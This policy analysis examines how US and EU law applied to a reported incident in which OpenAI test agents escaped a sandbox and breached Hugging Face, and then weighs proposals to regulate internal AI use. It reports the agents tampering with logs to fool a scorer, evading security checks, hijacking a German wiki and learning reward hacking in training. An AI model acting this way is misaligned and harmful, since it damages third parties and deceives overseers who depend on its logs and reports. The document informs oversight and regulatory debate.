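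Other companies soon reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Meta made a comparable disclosure in the following weeks. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED had warned in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to disclose, and its *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* named Google and Meta among the silent developers.

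### Was it a reportable incident in California?

SB 53 requires a report only if an incident fits one of its four categories.

| Category | What happened at Hugging Face | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury | No death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No |
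| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Agents tampered with their logs and evaded automated checks | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An OES spokesperson added that the act isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

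Snow's answer is clearly right about weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control, but deception is a closer question. OpenAI asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. They told Forlini that the agents had worked hard to alter the logs of their actions, mainly to convince an automated scorer that they had passed the test honestly. The agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

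The act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test measured hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the act "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. OpenAI's better argument is that the deception didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely, since the agents were trying to pass a test and did limited damage. A critic could reply that about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company, that OpenAI took a week to find out, and that more capable models could do far worse. SB 53 lets the developer make this judgement first, and OES has not disputed OpenAI's.

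The breach would almost certainly have been reportable under the July 2025 draft, which also counted loss of control that caused financial damage. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its servers, which surely cost it money. A similar breach in New York in 2027 would probably produce the same dispute as in California, because the two states' laws use the same four categories.

Even if the breach had qualified, SB 53 would have added little to what people learned about it. OpenAI would have had 15 days from 20 July to send a confidential report, and it told the public before that deadline. An earlier report could have mattered more, but as far as OpenAI knew in late May and on 27 June, nobody had yet been hurt or hacked, so staff had even less reason to think the law required one.

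### Did the duties on internal use apply?

SB 53 requires OpenAI's framework to cover internal use, but doesn't specify whether testing a model counts as internal use. OpenAI was running the models on its own network, which sounds like internal use, but staff were measuring them rather than relying on their work. The answer may not matter much, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers risks from development.

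Still, the escape alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on what the company promised in its framework. If OpenAI had promised to stop any test in which a model reached the internet without permission, its decision to continue on 27 June could have cost it up to $1 million. If it had promised only to investigate alerts, continuing would probably have been lawful.

The outside review can't resolve this. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. The review also left out the warnings in May. Mission Local gives the review's period as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July.

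California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack and may be able to obtain the missing evidence. OES might also have learned something from OpenAI's next summary of internal risks, due around the end of September on the standard schedule, but most legislators can't read these summaries. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

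### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had a reputation to defend, but the text of SB 1047 gives his claim some support.

The final bill required developers to tell the Attorney General about an AI safety incident within 72 hours. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an autonomous model's crimes. It had to do so in one of several listed ways, which included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both of these describe the Hugging Face breach well, and they can apply before anyone is hurt.

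The harder question is whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that it revealed an existing risk, or that hacking one company falls far short of $500 million of damage. But under SB 1047 this argument would have applied to the whole incident, whereas under SB 53 increased risk matters only if a model deceives its developer. Wiener is therefore probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report, if the models also met its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs.

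It is less clear that SB 1047 would have stopped the attack. If the alert on 27 June had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, eight days before the main attack began. To prevent the attack, the Attorney General's staff would then have had to understand the report, recognise its seriousness and act within about a week. OpenAI's staff had seen the alert and let the test continue, so the company might well have decided it had nothing to report.

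The bill's strictest rules might not have applied either. It would have banned a developer from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was evaluating its models, though the state could have questioned whether it was reasonable to continue after two warnings. The duties that applied before training began, including a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down, would have been more useful, and the annual outside audits might have been too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode AI, thinks the audits and the duty to take preventive measures could have begun to address incidents like this one.

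Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight Californian members of Congress who criticized SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the breach.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so it contacted the Commission well within the five days that the Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. In a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

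The law may not have covered the research model that carried out most of the attack. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released this one. Sol's part in the attack gives the Commission a stronger case that the law applied, because the Code's duties cover the development and testing of a model that is later placed on the market. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it had no duty to the Commission.

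OpenAI has been less consistent in reporting other incidents. Its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for about two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the company had submitted an incident report but wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this, listing the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly.

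### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had described the first requests under the AI Act. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that these went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered topics including security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

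The technology lawyer Barry Scannell argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He told Euronews that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during a test, and that it would be a stretch to call an escape "putting into service". This is a natural reading, since OpenAI was trying to contain its models, not supply them to anyone.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

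The comparison is awkward for the Commission, because laws on dangerous pathogens apply to the laboratory long before anything escapes. Under the official's rule, two companies could run the same careless test, and the Act would cover only the one whose model reached a European victim. Neither would know in advance whether it had to comply. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's September statement to Soares that providers must assess and mitigate risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with pretraining.

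A different theory avoids some of these problems. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI, as the provider of Sol, had identified the danger that Sol would leave a test and had taken adequate precautions, without having to prove that the escape itself was a form of deployment. The warnings of May and June would be good evidence that it hadn't. The theory is weaker for the research model, because the Commission would first have to show that the Act covered that model.

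The Commission's power to fine providers began only on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for a failure that ended in July. The Commission could reply that an inadequate risk assessment remains a violation until the company corrects it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission has asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. It had announced no investigation as of 6 December. If it fines either company, a court may have to decide how far the research exemption extends, which would be useful to every other developer.

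### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

American authorities have mostly used powers that don't depend on AI law. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and in late August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for records, but Mission Local reports that they have had little success.

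These powers have a practical advantage over SB 53 because an investigator can demand internal messages about the 27 June alert without first showing that the breach was a critical safety incident or that a model was on the market. Those messages might show whether managers knew about the warnings. But a subpoena only gathers evidence, and a state still needs to find a law that the company has broken.

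A civil lawsuit is already testing whether California's computer-crime statute applies to the breach. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. LASST wants a court order to stop further hacking by OpenAI's agents, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

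LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST must still prove knowledge. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The warnings of May and June support that allegation, but they don't show that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it discovered only afterwards. A court would have to decide which kind of knowledge the statute requires.

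LASST may also struggle to show that it is the right plaintiff. The new law refers to AI that has caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and the main victim was Hugging Face. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because it allows claims only by people, not companies, and covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### What the breach leaves untested

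The agents escaped while taking a hacking test, not while designing or training another model. The breach therefore offers little evidence on whether the law should respond to faster AI research, and it doesn't test the fear that a research model could secretly corrupt its successor. OpenAI's investigation did find that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, so training can teach a model bad habits as well as improve it. But this was a fault in the company's own training, not secret corruption by another model.

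The breach supports the criticism that duties begin too late, at release, more strongly for the EU's AI Act than for California's SB 53. The AI Act's coverage is doubtful largely because OpenAI never released the main model. SB 53's reporting rules don't depend on release, so the result in California would have been the same if a model already on sale had done all the damage. The obstacle there was the requirement that somebody be hurt. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, yet the state official responsible for incident reports saw no duty to send one. The breach is therefore the best evidence so far for the complaint that American laws define loss of control but require too little when it happens.

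Defenders of voluntary disclosure can also cite the case. Within a day of finding the evidence, OpenAI announced that it was responsible. It later published a 37-page report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, which they used in a 91-page analysis. OpenAI disclosed far more than SB 53 would have required in an incident report.

But Hugging Face had announced the hack by then, and an investigation might have led back to OpenAI whatever the company did. The German wiki had no operator watching for intruders. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders knew about that incident weeks before the company discussed it publicly. The EU's scientific advisers discussed such incidents at a special meeting on 9 October, which the European Commission lists on its website. According to Euronews, they raised concerns that many may go unreported. A company could even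 more easily keep quiet about a model that sabotaged research internally, because there would be no outside victim to notice.

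## Would regulating internal use expose trade secrets or restrict research?

The breaches of 2026 led to calls for companies to disclose more about their internal models. Companies can have good reasons to resist even if they have nothing to hide. A rival could copy a method from a public report, a spy could steal a report from a government office, and researchers could lose weeks waiting for permission to run an experiment. Most of these objections are strong against publishing the information but much weaker against showing it to a regulator in confidence. Research delays and, in the United States, free-speech claims can be a problem in both cases.

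### Secrets a few lines long

AI methods are unusually easy to copy. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. Someone who steals the design of a jet engine still has to build a factory, but a rival AI company could try out a stolen training method within days. It might not even need the code, because it could work out what to try from a report that a competitor had moved half its experiments to one technique.

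xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, took a similar argument to court. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, also accept that companies have legitimate secrets in how they build and evaluate models. They acknowledge that information given to a regulator could leak through a security breach or become public under a transparency law.

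American courts have been much more wary of laws that publish trade secrets than of laws that require companies to file them confidentially. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that a pesticide company's trade secrets were property. The government might have to compensate the company if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret, but it could still require the data as a condition of selling pesticides. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A state that requires an AI company to report how it uses its internal models is therefore less likely to lose in court if it keeps the reports confidential.

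### How the objections changed the law

SB 53 already included this concession by September 2025, when confidential summaries replaced published assessments of internal use. The change didn't satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association or TechNet, whose joint letter appears in the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They thought quarterly reporting was unnecessary, and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" against criminals and foreign adversaries, the reports could make people less safe. They also wanted the law to exempt trade secrets from disclosure altogether, so that companies wouldn't have to justify each redaction.

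The groups claimed support from Governor Newsom's expert group, but the passage they quoted doesn't fully support their position. The experts wrote that companies can publish general details of a risk but should first report specific vulnerabilities to the people who can fix them. This advice supports having a confidential channel, which the bill had just created.

The act also protects secrets in the documents that companies must publish. A developer can redact what it must to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Officials must "strongly consider" the same concerns before passing incident reports to other agencies.

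Developers can redact without anyone's approval. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves evidence for a later lawsuit, but the act gives the Attorney General no routine right to read it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. The act therefore limits what California's own officials can see, which is more than it needs to do to protect secrets from competitors.

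While the bill awaited Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* contrasted it with European law. In the EU, companies disclose their safety plans privately to an agency, whereas California's disclosures are more general but public. The contrast doesn't hold for internal use, where California's summaries are also private.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties cover what providers of general-purpose models submit. They limit how officials handle a company's secrets, but don't give the company a general right to withhold them.

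### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much a company can show an outsider without revealing it to competitors. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's team did about as much work at the company as two and a half full-time people would have done, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

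METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The case supports the companies in two ways. First, if the redacted evidence showed that one way of using research agents had produced most of the speed-up, publishing it would have taught every rival how to speed up too, and a report meant to warn people about acceleration would have caused more of it. Second, Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and might have refused if it had expected METR to publish everything.

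But METR read the redacted evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, so a company can show outsiders its most sensitive material without publishing it. If a nonprofit can read such material under an agreement, a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could too. A second reader would be useful, because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it.

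Outside reviewers with confidential access can also identify public statements that tell readers too little. Anthropic conceded that its research might already have more than doubled in speed, but only in the private version of its August risk report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Saying "roughly two" seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. METR explains in its review that it could make this criticism because Anthropic had shared the private version.

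Earlier reviews worked in much the same way, with fewer redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, the company shared an unredacted version. The public version omitted only five passages, according to the full review by METR (2026), and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. For another report, Anthropic gave METR some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration and the questions from its staff survey, which an outsider can hardly judge without seeing them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists both among the non-public evidence.

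Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons, had less success when he wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

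Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is sound in principle, but Anthropic has some reason to be cautious. In 2018 a different Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The safety of a confidential copy depends on the rules that bind whoever receives it, so a regulator whose staff could be prosecuted for leaking would be a safer recipient than a committee of politicians.

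### A target for spies

The trade groups' worry about theft applies to confidential reports as well as public ones, because hackers can steal them from the regulator. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told Congress that hackers had broken into its email and read messages from about 100 officials' accounts. Some of the messages contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

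AI companies aren't secure either. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their defences at roughly level three on RAND's five-level scale, enough to stop criminal gangs but not a well-resourced state. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview through a badly configured website before the planned announcement, and it later exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, by mistake. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Project Glasswing began.

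These lapses don't fully answer the objection, because a second copy still adds risk. If the company and the regulator each had an independent 10 percent chance of a breach in a given year, a document they both held would have a 19 percent chance of being stolen. The document's contents matter more. A regulator doesn't need to store model weights, and a thief would gain far less from a statement that a company monitors its models than from a list of the ways models had evaded the monitoring.

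Letting outsiders examine safeguards can also make a company more secure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The testers found ways round them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

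### Bank examiners and locked rooms

A regulator can avoid collecting a large file of company documents by reading them at the company. The OCC keeps examiners at the largest American banks throughout the year. They can read loan files and internal risk reports, and the law generally forbids the bank or anyone else from publishing their findings. A bank can show an examiner a legally privileged document and keep the right to withhold it from others. AI companies might answer inspectors more candidly under similar rules.

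Courts also use locked rooms to protect trade secrets. The federal court for San Francisco has a model order for trade secret lawsuits that lets one side's experts read the other's source code on a secured computer with no internet connection. They can't copy the code to another device, and can request only limited portions on paper. An AI regulator could read monitoring logs the same way at the company's office, and take away its conclusions but not the logs.

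The arrangement would be expensive. Kwon and Casper point out that it requires secure facilities, expert staff, and procedures that protect secrets without preventing a proper evaluation. Inspectors would also remember what they had read, and AI companies would be keen to hire them. American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave the government. For AI, the greater danger would be an inspector joining a rival of the company they had inspected, so a similar rule would have to cover competitors too.

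Secrecy can also protect a regulator from criticism. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its customers didn't know about them. Confidential inspection can answer the trade-secret objection, but it doesn't ensure that inspectors act on what they find. Publishing the number and general subject of unresolved findings at AI companies would put some pressure on the regulator without revealing anyone's methods.

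### Permission to experiment

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He accused leading companies of using fears about safety to obtain rules that would protect them from competition. A large company can afford a department to apply for approvals, while a small laboratory would have to take people away from research.

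Requiring approval could also slow safety research. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal model that look alarming by design. Researchers train "model organisms", for example, to misbehave, perhaps by cheating or hiding what they can do, so that they can study the behaviour. Suppose a safety team spends a week on each model and needs the results before it can start the next. If each model also had to wait a week for approval, the team would get through half as many in a year. A rule that required approval for models with dangerous tendencies would affect this team more than engineers trying to make the next product faster.

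The EU's legislators exempted some research from the AI Act, writing in Recital 25 that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Freedom of science is a good reason not to let officials decide which questions scientists may study, but a weaker reason to let a company keep its commercial research secret from a regulator, since science depends on researchers showing others their results.

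None of the enacted laws requires a company to get approval before using a model internally, so the objection to approvals applies mostly to proposals. Even a strict rule need not delay every experiment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies automatically screen all their internal models and fully evaluate only those that seem to need it. A small model organism with no access to the company's systems could then pass quickly, while a research agent that could edit training code would get more attention.

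Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that must publish unflattering findings may stop looking for them. Confidential reporting reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the regulator might object to what it reads. A safety team will probably test its monitoring more thoroughly if an honest report of failure doesn't automatically lead to a fine.

### Rivals that file nothing

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, but its earlier argument has some basis. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't apply to organisations that develop and use it without offering it to the Chinese public. Under those rules, a Chinese laboratory could run an internal research model without reporting on it, while its American competitor sent California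 a summary every three months.

The size of the disadvantage depends on what the law requires. If an American company with $10 billion in revenue assigned ten people to its reports, at a cost of $1 million each, it would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue. That would hardly decide a race with China, but having to wait several months before using each new model might. If the reports had to be published, a Chinese laboratory could read them and publish nothing in return.

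Public reports could also speed up competition among American companies. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer that discloses a large shift of computing power towards internal use. Its competitors might conclude that it was automating its research and hurry to do the same. They wouldn't see the disclosure if it went only to a regulator.

### Can a state compel a risk report?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2024, NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, used this principle against a California law that would have required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because companies would have had to give their opinions on which content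 was harmful. Companies would have given the assessments to the Attorney General on request, and the state would have kept them confidential, so confidentiality might not protect a compulsory AI reporting rule from a similar challenge. xAI's lawsuit over training data also includes a free-speech claim.

Reports on internal models should be easier to defend. The court worried that California was using the assessments to make companies restrict what children could see, but a question about whether a research model has disabled its monitoring does not concern what the public may read. Courts also give states more freedom to require plain facts about a business than opinions. A legislature could ask how many tests a model had failed instead of whether the company considered the risk acceptable. SB 53's summaries are more open to challenge because they describe the company's own judgement of risk.

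Inspections would avoid most of the speech problem but raise a separate question about searches. A law could address that question by letting a company challenge an inspection before a judge.

### Fifteen things a company could disclose

In a paper presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, Charnock and colleagues try to work out which information should go to whom. The paper covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure, whether or not the company also sells them. This scope is wider than the usual definition of internal deployment, so a company can't avoid questions about its research model by releasing the model.

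The paper lists fifteen disclosures in four categories. It discusses sensitivity mostly by category, so some judgements in this table extend its reasoning to individual items.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Why it might be sensitive | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones | Could reveal a new training run | Regulator first, public after a short delay |
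| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests relevant to AI research | Little; mainly the cost of testing | Public |
| Capabilities | Share of internal computing used to run these models | Reveals strategy and could encourage a race | Regulator; perhaps a rough public figure |
| Capabilities | Broad differences in ability from public models | Could alert rivals to an advance | Public in outline |
| Usage | Kinds of task | Little in general, a lot for specific workflows | Public in outline |
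| Usage | How long models work without human direction | Could attract criticism | Public in outline, details to the regulator |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training process that human experts review, and how | Could reveal weak oversight | Regulator |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place | Details could help an attacker or a model evade them | Public in outline, details to the regulator |
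| Safety mitigations | How the company has tried to defeat its safeguards | Could expose weaknesses | Regulator or trusted evaluator |
| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests of misbehaviour and of how easily people can monitor the model | Could damage the company's reputation | Public in outline |
| Governance | Prohibited uses | Little | Public |
| Governance | Rules for staff and ways to report concerns | Little, unless they are poor | Public |
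| Governance | Behaviours the company watches for, and its planned responses | Details could help a model avoid detection | Public in outline, details to the regulator |
| Governance | How the company reviews and updates its practices | Audit details could be sensitive | Public in outline |
| Governance | How many people have access, and how senior they are | Could help spies choose targets | Regulator; perhaps a rough public number |

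AI companies already publish some information about how they use their models internally. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview without making it generally available, and disclosed that staff using the model reported a fourfold average gain in productivity. Either company would struggle to argue that this kind of information is always too sensitive to release.

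Charnock and colleagues would start with four of the fifteen: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, the broad differences in ability, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that experts review. They chose these because they expect them to be useful at little cost or risk to the company. In their appendix, however, they suggest that the last might belong in a private summary because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

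A regulator would be particularly interested in such gaps, but would also need a way to check the figure. The paper acknowledges that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside had access to its models. It argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since false claims leave a written record. This seems too optimistic, because a record is of little use if nobody can compare it with the facts. The paper's better evidence is an assessment that METR published in May 2026, for which four direct competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each trusted METR with access to their most capable internal models.

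## Which proposals would close the gaps, and what would they cost?

The Hugging Face breach led to a rush of proposals. OpenAI asked California for a stricter law, members of Congress wrote new bills, and in December California legislators proposed limits on how far AI companies could automate their research. No legislature has passed any of these, and some would do little about internal models.

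The table shows whether each proposal applies before a model's release, responds to faster research, requires somebody to act on a danger, and lets an outsider check the company's claims.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Applies before release? | Responds to faster research? | Duty to act? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Requested 21 August; not law | Yes | No | Yes, to monitor and secure models | No |
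| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate 3 December | No, release is the trigger | No | Yes, to get approval | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Before Congress; no vote | Partly | No | Weak, with no binding safety standards | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Yes, if the regulator uses its power | Yes | Yes, by government staff |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic is revising it | Partly | Partly | Weak, because only a court can block a model | Weak, because evaluators certify themselves |
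| White House framework | In use but unpublished | No, it controls release | Not as far as anyone knows | Yes, in practice | Partly |
| Company-based regulation | Policy paper, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Depends on the duties chosen | Depends on the duties chosen |
| Amodei's waiting period | Essay, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, indirectly | Yes | Yes, in the wider plan |
| California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Introduced 7 December | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

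### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls.

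OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. The word "could" improves on the present law, because an incident could count even if nobody was hurt.

But the definition requires a victim outside the company, so it wouldn't cover a research model that weakened the code monitoring its successor. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over is a harder case, since a disused public wiki may hold nothing confidential. The request also has no provision on research speed. The developer would do the monitoring itself, so outsiders couldn't tell how well it worked.

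Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI said that its own stricter safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had told Governor Newsom that large companies could absorb compliance costs but early-stage ones often couldn't.

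Suppose the monitoring cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 4 percent for one earning $500 million. The smaller developer would be at a real disadvantage, but most start-ups would pay nothing because they never train a model above SB 53's computing threshold. The companies most at risk are well-funded newcomers that have trained a frontier model but have few customers. California could exempt them by limiting the duty to large developers, but the duty would then not cover newcomers with dangerous models. Kimura accepts that the rules might be necessary even if they also help OpenAI.

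Others were suspicious of OpenAI's motives. The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking, then take credit for restraining them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found OpenAI's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

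The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

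All three bills will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Critics object to laws that are triggered by release, and this bill keeps that trigger. If a company finished a model in January and applied for approval in July, it could spend those six months using the model to help build its successor without approval. If officials then refused to approve the release, the company could keep using the model internally.

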